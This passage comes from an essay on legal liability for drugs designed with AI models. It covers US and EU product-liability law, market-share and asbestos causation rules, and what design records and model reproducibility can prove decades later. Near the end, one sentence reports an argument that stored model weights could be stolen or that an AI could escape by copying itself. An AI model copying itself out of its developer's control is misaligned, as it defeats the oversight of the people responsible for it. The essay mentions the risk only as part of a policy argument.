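A developer could still rely on the reasoning in the DuPont case. A general chatbot that a chemist consults is much like Teflon. A model built for drug discovery, such as GPT-Rosalind, is closer to a part designed for a particular use. The developer's argument is even weaker for an AI agent that proposes molecules, reads the test results and picks the final candidate, because a court might find that the system had some control over the drug's design.

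### Charts, mushrooms and predictions

Unlike Teflon, which is a physical material, an AI model supplies information, and US courts have disagreed about when faulty information can be a defective product. In Aetna v. Jeppesen (1981), a case about a 1964 airliner crash near Las Vegas, a federal appeals court treated a pilot's chart as a product. Two views on the chart seemed to have the same scale, although one covered five times the distance of the other.

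In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), the same court refused to treat a book as a product. Two people had used a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The court compared a chart to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. It suggested that software might be a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for.

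A toxicity score is more like the chart, especially if a program uses it to discard candidates without anyone reading it. A chatbot's long explanation of why a molecule looks promising is more like the book, because the chemist has to judge the argument. Many AI systems produce both, and a court might treat the score as a product and the explanation as advice.

Even if the model is a product, a wrong prediction does not automatically make it defective. The toxicity model in the earlier example catches 80% of dangerous molecules. If every miss counted as a malfunction, strict liability would make the developer pay for errors that no known design could avoid. A court could instead ask whether the model performed worse than users had reason to expect, which would depend partly on whether the developer had promised to catch 80% or 95%.

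### Whether an AI model is part of a pill

EU law settles part of this argument by defining software as a product. The directive's recitals mention AI systems and treat their developers as manufacturers, but exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. A model that first reaches the EU market in 2027 is therefore a product, unless it is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. A protein-design model that a university gives away could fall under this exception.

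A court would probably not hold the model's manufacturer liable as the maker of a defective component. Article 8 makes component manufacturers liable, but a component must be "integrated into, or inter-connected with" the final product. The pill contains no software. The model influenced a choice in 2027 and had no connection with the pill that the patient swallowed in 2033. If the model counted as a component, the spreadsheet in which the chemists compared prices might count as one too.

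An AI model in an implant's control software, by contrast, would be a component of the implant. The model's developer would have a defence under Article 11(1)(f) if the fault came from the implant's design or the implant maker's instructions. For example, the maker might have told the developer to allow a dose that turned out to be too high.

The patient could instead argue that the AI model itself is a defective product. The directive protects anyone injured by a defective product, not only its buyer. But the patient would have to show that the model was less safe than people were entitled to expect, and that the design company would have chosen a safer drug without the defect. The directive does not make clear whether such an indirect causal link is enough, and no court has decided the question.

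A design file may provide another basis for liability. The directive treats a "digital manufacturing file" as a product if it contains the information needed to make a physical item by controlling machinery automatically. The example in the recitals is a faulty design file for a 3D printer. A file that makes a DNA synthesiser assemble a sequence letter by letter seems to fit this definition, but a drawing of a small molecule doesn't, because a chemist still has to work out how to make it.

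A design company is not liable for a pill that it did not put on the market, but it could be liable for the manufacturing file. Selling that file to a company in the EU could count as putting it on the market. If an AI agent sent its design straight to the synthesiser, the claimant might also try to hold the model developer responsible for the file.

The manufacturer's production process would weaken a liability claim based on the design file. For a protein drug, the synthesiser makes only the first piece of DNA, and years later a factory makes the drug from cells descended from those that received it. The defendant would argue that the file produced a laboratory sample, not the dose the patient took. That defence is weaker if the harmful sequence passed unchanged through every step.

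A claimant who can't show that the directive covers the model developer would have to prove fault under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier where AI was involved, but withdrew it. Several members of the European Parliament want new liability rules, including Brando Benifei, whom Jahangir (2026) interviewed in October for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

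### What US law requires of AI developers

No US federal statute sets liability rules for AI models in general, so courts apply existing law. The best-known ruling so far came in Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), where a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Judge Conway let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) reports that Google had not run the chatbot but stayed in the case because it had allegedly supplied the underlying technology while knowing the risks. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

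The ruling shows that a supplier of AI technology can remain a defendant, but it was a trial judge's early decision and doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot also talked to the boy directly, whereas in the invented case chemists, trials, a regulator and a doctor all come between the model and the patient. The American Law Institute is drafting principles on civil liability for AI, which judges could choose to follow.

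The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would change the law on liability more than any other pending federal bill. It would make an AI developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about its system or, under strict liability, a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. A patient who challenges the design would usually have to show that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative, and so would have to describe a better AI model as well as a better drug.

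The bill would treat the design company as a "deployer", someone who uses an AI system. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If it had done neither, a court would have to dismiss it from the case on request, provided the developer was also in the case and able to pay. Ignoring a cancer warning might not count as misuse, because reading and weighing warnings is part of the model's intended use. Training the model further on the company's own data might not count as a substantial modification if the developer had anticipated it.

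The new federal claim would therefore fall mainly on the model developer, even where the design company made the worse mistake. The patient could still sue the design company for negligence under state law. This allocation may suit a consumer who buys a chatbot, but it seems poorly suited to a firm whose chemists chose one molecule out of two hundred.

Other proposals would protect developers. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI tools, provided that the developers publish certain information about their models. It is unclear whether the shield would apply when the user is a drug company's chemist, who has no client. A 2026 Illinois bill proposed shielding developers of the most powerful models from claims over very large disasters that they did not cause intentionally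 or recklessly. It probably would not cover a drug that causes thirty extra cancers.

Proposals from October 2026 focus on AI agents. Senators Hawley and Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators liable for hacking by agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Hawley's support for new AI rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026).

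### Dividing responsibility by layers

If several firms contributed to the harm, a court may have to divide the cost between them. Hilbert, in PNAS, proposes doing this by tracing the human decisions behind an AI system's output. People choose the system's objective, train the system, deploy it for a particular use, give it instructions, and monitor it for problems afterwards. At each stage, a court would ask whether a party made a deliberate choice, whether that choice caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how large the party's share should be. A party would bear a larger share if its intentions were more specific to the harmful output.

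The table applies this to the five mistakes from 2027 that the previous section described.

| What went wrong | Layer | Firm likely to bear most |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | Training | Model developer, but less if it had published the error rate |
| Overridden warning | Checking afterwards | Design company |
| Missing objective | Instructions | Design company |
| Misread output | Deployment or instructions | Model developer if its documentation misled the team, otherwise the design company |
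| Skipped test | Checking afterwards | Whichever firm cancelled the test |

Under the framework, liability usually falls on the firms closer to the patient. The developer chose how the model would learn, but the design company chose the molecule, and the manufacturer chose to sell it to people. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The die's maker is responsible for how it is weighted and for warning about dangerous results, but does not pick the number that comes up.

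Hilbert's layers describe an AI system, so they have no obvious place for the trials and the 2033 decision to sell the drug. They also don't give each firm a percentage share. Even if every output depends on human choices, some of those choices may have been reasonable, and a careful firm should not pay under a negligence rule just because it took part. Hilbert accepts that dividing the shares is difficult when several firms build one system, and suggests the Superfund law on hazardous waste as one model. Under that law, a contributor must prove how small its share was. This would help a patient whose evidence had disappeared, but a developer that had deleted a customer's data at the customer's request could also lose.

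Article 12 of the EU directive provides for joint liability, which makes each liable firm responsible for the whole amount, so the firms' shares matter less to the patient. Suppose a court finds all three firms liable, awards the patient €1 million, and assigns 50% to the manufacturer, 35% to the design company and 15% to the model developer. The patient could collect the full amount from the developer, which would then have to pursue the other two for €850,000. Under the AI LEAD Act, by contrast, a developer and deployer that were both at fault would each be liable only for the harm their own conduct caused.

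### What contracts can change

Firms often decide in advance, by contract, who will bear such a loss. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to what the customer paid in the previous year, and AI suppliers have used similar caps. If the design company paid $300,000 a year for the model and later had to pay $30 million in thirty cancer cases, it might recover only 1% from the developer. Contracts can also require the customer to cover claims that arise from its use of the model. The protection AI suppliers advertise to customers usually concerns copyright claims and would not help with a cancer claim.

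Article 15 of the directive prevents firms from using such terms against the injured person, so the patient could still recover in full from any liable firm. The cap may well still apply between the firms, subject to national contract law. The directive also allows a manufacturer to waive its right to recover from a small software company whose defective component it used.

The AI LEAD Act would go further by banning terms in a developer's contracts with deployers that "unreasonably" limit the developer's liability. A court would still have to decide whether a limit of one year's fees is reasonable when the harm may take 16 years to appear.

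### Whether model developers should pay

In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Sharkey (2024) argues that developers of general AI models may be liable for a defective component even if they disclaim responsibility for what customers build. Sharkey thinks lawsuits would force companies to look for risks and disclose them, as they have with medicines. If forty design companies each discover that the same model misses the same kind of toxicity, the developer may be the only firm that can see the pattern, because each company knows only about its own failure.

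Sharkey also relies on Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that makers of ship equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. The precedent is weaker than it looks because DeVries was a maritime case about equipment that required such parts, while a drug-design model does not require anyone to choose a carcinogen. The California Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in O'Neil on similar facts.

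The first argument against developer liability is the DuPont court's point that a supplier can't be an expert in every customer's product. The manufacturer has the trial data and decides whether to sell, while the developer may never learn which molecule its customer chose. Liability might also lead developers to withdraw, as DuPont did. A firm worried about being sued for a wrong toxicity prediction could stop its model from answering toxicity questions, and design companies would lose a useful warning.

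Long latency also weakens the deterrent effect of liability, because a payment due in 2050 is cheap to fund in 2027 and a start-up may not expect to survive that long.

An important difference from the Teflon case is that DuPont could not see what Vitek was doing with its film, while a developer that runs its model on its own servers can log every request, correct errors and cut off a customer. The developer can also measure how often the model's predictions are wrong. These abilities make complete immunity hard to justify, especially for a model sold specifically for drug design.

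Applying the rule for implant materials to AI models would be a sensible compromise. A model developer would be liable if the patient could show that the harmful design resulted from the model performing worse than its published accuracy, or from a weakness the developer knew about and concealed. The manufacturer would remain liable for the drug. The rule would give developers a reason to test their models carefully, but also to publish very little, so a regulator or a contract would have to require them to state error rates. A patient suing in 2050 would also need the test results from 2027 to have been kept.

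## When the responsible producer cannot be identified

Someone who took an unbranded copy of a drug, or worked with a material that an employer bought from several suppliers, may be unable to find out decades later whose product it was. Claimants normally have to prove whose product harmed them, and those who can't will lose even if that type of product clearly caused their disease. Since the 1940s some courts have relaxed the requirement, first for a hunting accident and later for DES and asbestos.

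### Two hunters

The modern rule began with the Supreme Court of California's *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Charles Summers was hunting quail with two companions, who both shot at a bird in his direction even though they could see him. A pellet hit him in the eye, and nobody could tell who had fired it because both companions had used the same kind of gun and shot.

On the ordinary standard of proof, Summers would have lost against both men, because each was only 50% likely to have fired the pellet. The court instead required each hunter to prove that he had not fired it. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole loss. The court reasoned that both had been careless towards Summers and that otherwise both might escape liability. The solution was fairly easy because one of the two had certainly fired the pellet and both were in court.

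### DES and market-share liability

Judith Sindell's mother took DES while pregnant, and Sindell later developed a tumour. About 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula, and pharmacists filled prescriptions with whichever brand they had. Sindell sued eleven companies, and five were still defendants when the case reached the California Supreme Court.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California refused to apply the hunters' rule unchanged, because the company that made the pills might not be among the defendants. It also rejected the argument that the companies had acted together. They had relied on one another's tests and marketing, but firms in most industries do that, and it did not amount to a shared plan to sell an unsafe drug.

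A third argument came from Hall v. Du Pont (1972), in which blasting caps had injured 13 children in 12 separate explosions. A federal judge let the claim proceed against six manufacturers, nearly the whole US industry, partly because they had delegated some safety work to their trade association and so arguably controlled the risk together. The California court thought this reasoning did not suit 200 firms whose standards came largely from the FDA.

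The court then created market-share liability by four votes to three. A claimant must sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each maker pays a part of the damages equal to its share of sales, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills her mother took. One company had already left Sindell's case by showing that it began making DES only after she was born. In Brown v. Superior Court (1988), the same court confirmed that a maker owes only its own share, even if other makers are not part of the case.

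New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, addressed the problem in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), when nearly 500 similar cases were pending in the state. Lawyers in California had spent years trying to calculate local market shares before settling on national ones, so the New York court used national shares from the start. It also went further than California by making a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy pay even if it could prove that it had not made the pills the plaintiff's mother took. The majority based liability on the risk each company had created for the public, and thought that a company should not escape liability because its pill had a recognisable shape.

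Judge Mollen disagreed with that part. He would have released any company that could prove its innocence and made the rest jointly responsible for the full amount. The Dutch Supreme Court took a similar position in 1992, holding that each DES producer could be liable for a victim's whole loss.

### Courts that refused

Many US courts rejected market share liability. The highest courts of Missouri and Iowa ruled against DES claimants who could not name a manufacturer, and the Iowa court said that any change should come from the legislature. Illinois followed in 1990, a decision that *Illinois Rejects Market Share Liability* (Zitzer and Ginsberg, 1991) attributes to the court's unwillingness to abandon a traditional principle. Ohio's supreme court also held in 1998 that a claimant must link the injury to a specific defendant's product, according to Lexplug's *Sutowski v. Eli Lilly & Co*.

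Asbestos claimants have been no more successful in using market share liability. Reed Smith's *The Continuing Demise of Market Share Liability*, a survey by a law firm that defends manufacturers, lists refusals in Louisiana and by Maryland's highest court in 2019. A common reason is that asbestos products contain different kinds and amounts of fibre, so a company's sales are a poor measure of the danger it created.

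### Asbestos and several employers

British courts dealt with asbestos claims by looking at exposure instead of sales. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd* (2002), the House of Lords heard the cases of three men who had developed mesothelioma after several firms exposed them to asbestos. One of them, Mr Matthews, had worked for one factory for about six weeks in 1973, for another employer from 1973 to 1981, and earlier for a firm that could no longer be sued. Scientists could not tell which exposure had caused his cancer.

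The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the victim could recover damages from any employer that had wrongfully increased his risk. Lord Bingham accepted that an employer might pay for a disease it had not caused, but thought it a greater injustice to leave the victim with nothing. Without this rule, he noted, an employer could escape all mesothelioma claims by hiring only men who had already breathed too much asbestos elsewhere.

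The judges had not decided how much each employer owed, a question the House of Lords considered in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006). Mr Barker had been exposed while working for two employers, in 1958 and 1962, and later while working for himself as a plasterer. The first employer was insolvent and had no known insurer, so the lower courts ordered the second, by then called Corus, to pay all the damages, less 20% for Barker's own carelessness.

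The Lords reversed this by four votes to one, according to CMS's *House of Lords judgment on proportionate damages for asbestos claims*. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that Corus was liable for creating a risk, not for proven harm, so it should pay only for its share of the risk. He compared this to a raffle, in which someone who buys a whole book of tickets is more likely to win than someone who buys one.

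Hoffmann also limited the exception to cases in which the other possible cause worked in the same way. It might apply where the possible causes were two kinds of harmful dust, but it would not apply where a man's lung cancer might have come from either asbestos or smoking.

The decision was hard on victims. In one of the cases decided with Barker's, insolvent employers accounted for 83.22% of the exposure, so the family could collect less than 17% of the damages. Parliament intervened within three months, after what the Insurance Law Monthly article *Compensation Act 2006* describes as a major public outcry. Under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, each employer that negligently exposed a mesothelioma victim to asbestos is liable for the whole loss. An employer that pays can recover contributions from the others, usually in proportion to the length of exposure.

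The act covers no other disease. James Heneghan died of lung cancer in 2013, and the six employers sued over his death accounted for 35.2% of his asbestos exposure, according to the High Court's *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks Ltd & Ors*. The Court of Appeal extended the Fairchild exception to his disease, but each employer had to pay only its share of the damages, according to the At Work Partnership.

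### What each rule pays

Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million for a disease caused by a drug that three companies sold in identical form. Company A had 40% of sales, B had 35% and C had 25%. C has closed, so the patient can sue only A and B.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof of who made the pill | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Several liability by market share (California, New York) | $400,000 | $350,000 | $750,000 |
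| Washington's rule, if A proves its share and B cannot | $400,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $533,333 | $466,667 | $1,000,000 |

Under the ordinary standard of proof, the patient loses against A because there is only a 40% chance that A made the pills. Under several liability, each company pays only its own share, so the patient bears C's 25%. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full amount from either A or B. The table shows the result if A and B then divide C's share in proportion to their own. Washington's courts first presume that the companies in the case had equal shares. A company can reduce its share by proving its actual sales, and those that can't prove theirs make up the difference.

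The gap between the two main rules grows over time as producers close. If A had also closed before the patient sued, the patient would recover $350,000 under several liability and the full $1 million, all from B, under joint and several liability.

### Copies of one molecule

All these rules relax only the requirement to prove which producer was responsible. The claimant still has to show that the product caused the disease and that each defendant did something that makes it legally liable. Market-share liability also requires an identical product, the same risk from every source, and reliable sales figures. The British exception instead requires a record of exposure.

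An AI-designed drug can meet these conditions once its patent expires and a dozen firms sell copies. If the danger lies in the molecule itself, every copy carries it, just as every DES pill did. A patient who took copies from several pharmacies in the 2040s and fell ill in the 2060s would be in much the same position as Sindell. The rule would not work if the danger came from an impurity at one factory, because the other firms' pills would not contain it.

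In the United States, a market-share rule would not help a patient with most warning claims against generic drug makers, because federal law bars those claims and the rule only divides liability that already exists. The rule is more promising for an AI-designed chemical or material made by several factories. In the EU, a distributor that can't name its supplier becomes liable, so the claimant may not need market shares.

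Chemical analysis may sometimes identify the producer. In the US litigation over firefighting foam that contained PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, the parties are collecting data on which chemicals are present at a sample of sites. Shireman's *Unmasking PFAS* (2025) describes this as a departure from pure market-share liability. An AI-designed material might also be traceable to its manufacturer if manufacturers used different processes.

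### Many designs from one model

These rules fit poorly when one AI model has helped to design thousands of different molecules. One may cause cancer, another may damage the liver, and most may be harmless, so a company's share of their combined sales does not indicate how likely it is to have harmed a particular patient. The patient will also usually know who made the drug, so there is no need to divide liability by market share.

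Using the same model would not make companies responsible for one another's products. Forty companies that all rely on one toxicity model resemble the DES makers that relied on each other's tests, and the California court called such reliance common industrial practice. Hall v. Du Pont would be a closer parallel if a few companies dominated a market and agreed, through a trade association, to adopt one model as their safety check. A court might then find that they jointly controlled the risk. But courts have rarely accepted this reasoning outside Hall, which involved blasting caps.

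Sometimes the unknown party could be the model developer. Suppose surviving files show that a design company used either model A or model B to check a drug, but not which one. Across the industry, 60% of such checks used A, which misses 20% of dangerous molecules, and 40% used B, which misses 40%. Out of 1,000 dangerous molecules, A would check 600 and miss 120, while B would check 400 and miss 160. B's developer would be responsible for 57% of the misses but only 40% of the checks. Dividing damages by market share alone would therefore charge the wrong amounts, so a court would also need the error rates. Wisconsin's version of the DES rule could account for those rates, because a jury assesses the risk that each company created.

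The British rule could also apply to different molecules, provided they cause harm in the same way. Suppose a patient took one AI-designed drug for three years and a similar one for four, and both can cause the same rare cancer by the same mechanism. A court could divide liability between the makers three to four, adjusted for dose. Courts have not settled whether the rule extends from employers to drug makers. It probably would not cover a patient with a common cancer, since the disease might have had an unrelated cause.

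### A flaw shared by every user of a model

If the same toxicity model wrongly cleared several drugs, patients who took different ones could argue that its developer is liable to all of them. No court appears to have decided such a claim. The patients would not need market-share liability, because the developer is known, but they would need to prove that the model's flaw made a difference in each case.

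Patients can't prove that the model was flawed just by showing that drugs that passed its check were harmful. Companies usually drop the dangerous molecules that a model flags, so nearly all the harmful drugs on sale will be ones it missed, however good it is. If 12 drugs that passed later turn out to cause cancer, the patients would still have to show how many dangerous molecules the model should have caught and did not.

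They could do this by rerunning the stored model on chemicals with known effects. Say the developer had promised that the model would catch 80% of carcinogens, and an expert tests it on 20 known carcinogens from the 12 drugs' chemical family. The model should catch about 16. If its true catch rate were 80%, it would catch eight or fewer in only about one in 10,000 such tests, so a result of eight would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The expert would have to check that the 20 chemicals resembled the drugs and that the developer's promise covered that family.

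The model's miss rate for this family is then 60% instead of the promised 20%. Of every 60 dangerous molecules it missed, a model with the promised rate would have caught 40. So there is a 67% chance that the flaw explains why the model cleared a given drug. In the earlier example with a chemically unrelated replacement, a correct warning had about an 86% chance of sparing the patient. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 57% chance that the flaw harmed the patient, which is enough for a civil claim.

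When the flaw is smaller, no claimant can show that it probably caused the miss. If a flaw makes the model catch 70% of carcinogens instead of 80%, the miss rate rises from 20% to 30%, and the flaw accounts for only a third of the misses. As with relative risk, the miss rate must more than double before the flaw is the more probable explanation.

Each patient would also have to link their own drug to the flawed version of the model and prove that the drug caused their disease. A group claim over PFAS shows how the first step can fail. Kevin Hardwick, who had the chemicals in his body, wanted to represent about 11.8 million Ohio residents. In 2023 a federal appeals court rejected the claim because he had not traced the chemicals to the companies he sued, and his complaint rarely described what any one of them had done, according to Claims Journal's *3M, DuPont Defeat Massive Class Action over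 Forever Chemicals* (2023). Hardwick filed again in 2024, and on 20 March 2026 a court in Ohio let the new case proceed but immediately asked an appeals court to review its decision, The National Law Review reports.

When people took different drugs and have different diseases, a more realistic arrangement is to decide the shared question of whether the model was flawed once and leave the rest to separate trials. US federal courts already group similar injury cases before a single judge for the early stages, as they have done with the firefighting foam cases.

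### Paying for harm a firm may not have caused

Justice Richardson, dissenting in Sindell, objected that a company could have to pay although it probably had nothing to do with the claimant's injury. In the example above, there is a 60% chance that company A did not make the patient's pills, yet it pays $400,000. Richardson also thought the rule gave these claimants an advantage over ordinary ones, who have to find the right defendant and hope that it can pay. He feared that companies would hold back useful drugs if they might face claims a generation later over products that had met the standards of their time. He wanted the legislature to decide.

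The fairness argument is clearer across many cases. If the drug injures 100 patients and each loses $1 million, A's pills harmed about 40. Under several liability, A pays each patient $400,000, or $40 million in total, which is about the harm it caused. It would pay nothing under ordinary proof. Under joint and several liability it would pay about $53 million once C had closed, so Richardson's objection has more force against that rule. Parliament accepted this result for mesothelioma, where every defendant had wrongfully exposed the victim to a known danger.

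New York's version is harder to defend on these grounds, because it makes a company pay even when it can prove that it did not harm the claimant. It also uses shares of the national market, so what a company pays corresponds less closely to the harm it caused in the state. The court admitted this and relied on the companies' culpability instead.

The deterrence argument is that companies that expect to pay nothing have less reason to look for slow harm. Without a special rule, the three companies would sell a drug that causes $100 million of injuries and pay nothing, purely because their pills look alike. The California majority added that the companies had helped create the gap in the evidence by selling a drug whose effects took years to appear.

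The same reasoning could support proportional liability for a flawed AI model. If the flaw explains a third of the misses, the developer pays nothing under the ordinary standard of proof, but if it explains two thirds, the developer may have to pay every patient in full. Making the developer pay a third or two thirds of each loss would match the harm more closely and give developers a reason to fix small flaws as well as large ones.

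English judges have resisted that step outside a few industrial diseases. In Gregg v Scott (2005), a doctor's careless delay had reduced a cancer patient's chance of long-term survival, and the House of Lords refused to award damages for the lost chance alone. Lord Hoffmann later explained in Barker that allowing the claim would in effect have extended the Fairchild exception to all medical negligence. A shared-model claim would raise the same concern, because almost any prediction from a toxicity model changes someone's chance of being harmed.

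## What a design record must contain

To find out why the design company chose this molecule, an investigator in 2050 has to reconstruct a few months of work from 2027. By then the chemists may have retired and the model may be out of service, so most of the answer has to come from the design record, the stored evidence of how the company arrived at the design. The record has to be detailed enough for the investigator to tell whether the model made a wrong prediction or the company ignored a warning, failed to ask a question, misread an output or skipped a test.

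| Item | Question it helps to answer | Who should keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version, with a hash of its weights | Which model made the prediction, and is a stored copy the same one? | Model developer, with a copy of the hash at the design company |
| Prompts, uploaded files and tool calls | What did the team ask for, and did it ask about cancer? | Design company and model developer |
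| Sampling settings and software versions | Could another run have given a different answer? | Model developer and design company |
| All outputs, including rejected candidates | Was a safer molecule available? | Design company and model developer |
| Predicted hazards, with the model's error rates | Did the model flag the drug, and how much weight did a flag deserve? | Design company; model developer for the error rates |
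| Human approvals | Who chose the molecule, and what had they seen? | Design company |
| Test plans and results, including cancelled tests | Did anyone check the prediction? | Contract laboratory, design company and manufacturer |
| Link from the design to a production batch | Did the patient take the molecule in the file? | Manufacturer |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and changing one character gives a completely different result. Nobody has found two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. If the developer gives customers a hash of them, an investigator can check decades later that a stored copy is the model that made the prediction. A customer who uses the model on the developer's servers never has the weights, so can't compute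 the hash without the developer's help.

A design record must name both the model and the service used to access it, because the same model's output can vary more on one service than on another. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent identical requests to the same version of Claude Haiku 4.5 through two services. Over five runs in a day, the output varied on 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's own service, but on only two through Amazon's.

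An approval record is useful only if it shows what the person approved. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm that requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment before its AI agent sends it. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a user's click to confirm. Zhao still counts the email as a breach, because the firm's separate authorisation server held no approval naming the recipient and the attachment. The equivalent approval in a design record would name the molecule, list the warnings on the screen at the time, and be stored on a system that the agent cannot write to, though it would not show what the chemist understood.

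Drugs change names before they reach patients, so the link between a design record and a batch is easy to lose. Nimbus called its psoriasis drug NDI-034858, Takeda renamed it TAK-279, and doctors will know it as zasocitinib. Small molecules already have a stable identifier, the InChIKey, a 27-character code computed from the structure. A hash of the amino-acid sequence can identify a protein in the same way. The manufacturer then has to connect that code to the batch number on the box. Materials are harder to identify because two samples with the same formula can behave differently if they were heated or milled differently. The record therefore has to include the production conditions.

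### Dividing the work

The duties in the table mostly depend on who has the information. The design company has the widest duty because it sees both the model's output and what people did with it. A contract laboratory should keep its raw measurements as well as the summary it sends to its customer.

The developer and the design company should both have evidence of the prompts and outputs, so that an investigator can compare the two. A developer that has promised to delete its customers' data could still keep a hash of each request and each reply, which takes 64 bytes per exchange. The hashes reveal nothing about the molecule, provided that the firms add a secret random number to each text before hashing it so that outsiders can't test guesses. If the design company produced its file in 2050, an investigator could use the developer's hashes to check whether anyone had changed a text or left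 out an exchange.

### Why running the model again is no substitute

If the developer still had the model, an investigator could rerun the 2027 prompt. Rerunning often works for a specialised toxicity model that scores molecules, because the same weights and input give almost exactly the same score. It is much less reliable for language models and the agents built on them.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Two runs can therefore diverge early and end with different candidates. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the model always take the most probable token, and fixing the seed makes the random picks repeatable, but developers do not always allow these settings. Eight of the 14 commercial services in Suzuki's study rejected a temperature of zero. *Agents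 of Discovery* (2025), a physics study, used OpenAI's programming interface when it had no seed setting.

Even without random picks, the arithmetic can vary. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions matters. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason why the same request gives different answers. The company asked one model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York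 City".

Engineers can fix this by making the order of additions independent of the group. With that change, all 1,000 answers were the same, but in a separate speed test the server took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Later versions had smaller slowdowns. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average of 34%, and Suzuki measured 18%.

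Few commercial services seem to offer this yet. In Suzuki's study, the 14 services judged whether public documents about blood glucose meters met particular requirements. Each of 70 prompts was run five times on each of two days. None of the services returned the same output every time, and 12 changed at least one verdict, for example from "Satisfied" to "Not satisfied". Within a single day, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 of the 70 prompts and its cited passages on 23. Flagging a molecule as a possible cancer risk is a similar kind of verdict.

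When a model flags molecules as dangerous, its borderline flags are probably the least repeatable. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four models on several kinds of processor and found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. A model will usually repeat a flag it gave with near certainty but may not repeat a borderline one, and borderline flags are more likely to be disputed in court.

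Suzuki also built a system that reproduced every output byte for byte across reruns, interruptions and different days. When it ran on another model of processor, 34 of 776 verdicts changed. A design company can't expect to find a working 2027 processor in 2050, so it might not be able to reproduce the original output even if it ran its own model with great care.

The model may also have changed or become unavailable. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti, 2026) tracked four GPT models on materials-science tasks for 18 months and found that their performance varied by 9% to 43%. The translation study *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (2026) reports that a Google model began returning empty answers to 185 of 300 requests, although its name, the code and the prompts were unchanged. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found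 that ten of the 15 models it named were no longer available in August 2026.

### What old weights are still good for

The weights are worth keeping even if no single output can be reproduced, because an investigator can run the model many times. Suppose a stored language model flags the drug as a cancer risk in 800 of 1,000 runs. If the 2027 file contains one run without a flag, that is unsurprising, since it should happen one time in five. If the file contains six runs and none has a flag, the chance of that result is 0.2^6, or about one in 16,000, and the investigator should ask whether the settings were different or someone removed the other runs. The weights also let an expert test the model on chemicals with known effects, which a claim about a shared flaw would need.

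In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those it uses heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. It cited safety, users' attachment to particular models, research and the models' possible welfare, but did not mention liability. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the commitment went beyond anything seen at other AI labs. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that model, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process.

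The promise may not help a patient in 2050, because it ends with the company and covers the weights but not the software that ran them. Suzuki recommends also archiving the software, drivers, settings and outputs, because the outputs are all that remains once the hardware is gone. *On model weight preservation* argues that keeping a model's weights could be reckless if the model turned out to be dangerous enough, for instance at designing biological weapons, because someone might steal the weights or the AI might escape by copying itself. Developers could therefore have the most reason to delete the models that are best at biology.

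### Showing that nobody changed the record

A stored file is weak evidence if its owner could have edited it at any time in 23 years. A hash chain makes later edits visible. The program combines each new record with the hash of the previous entry and hashes the result:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every record before it.

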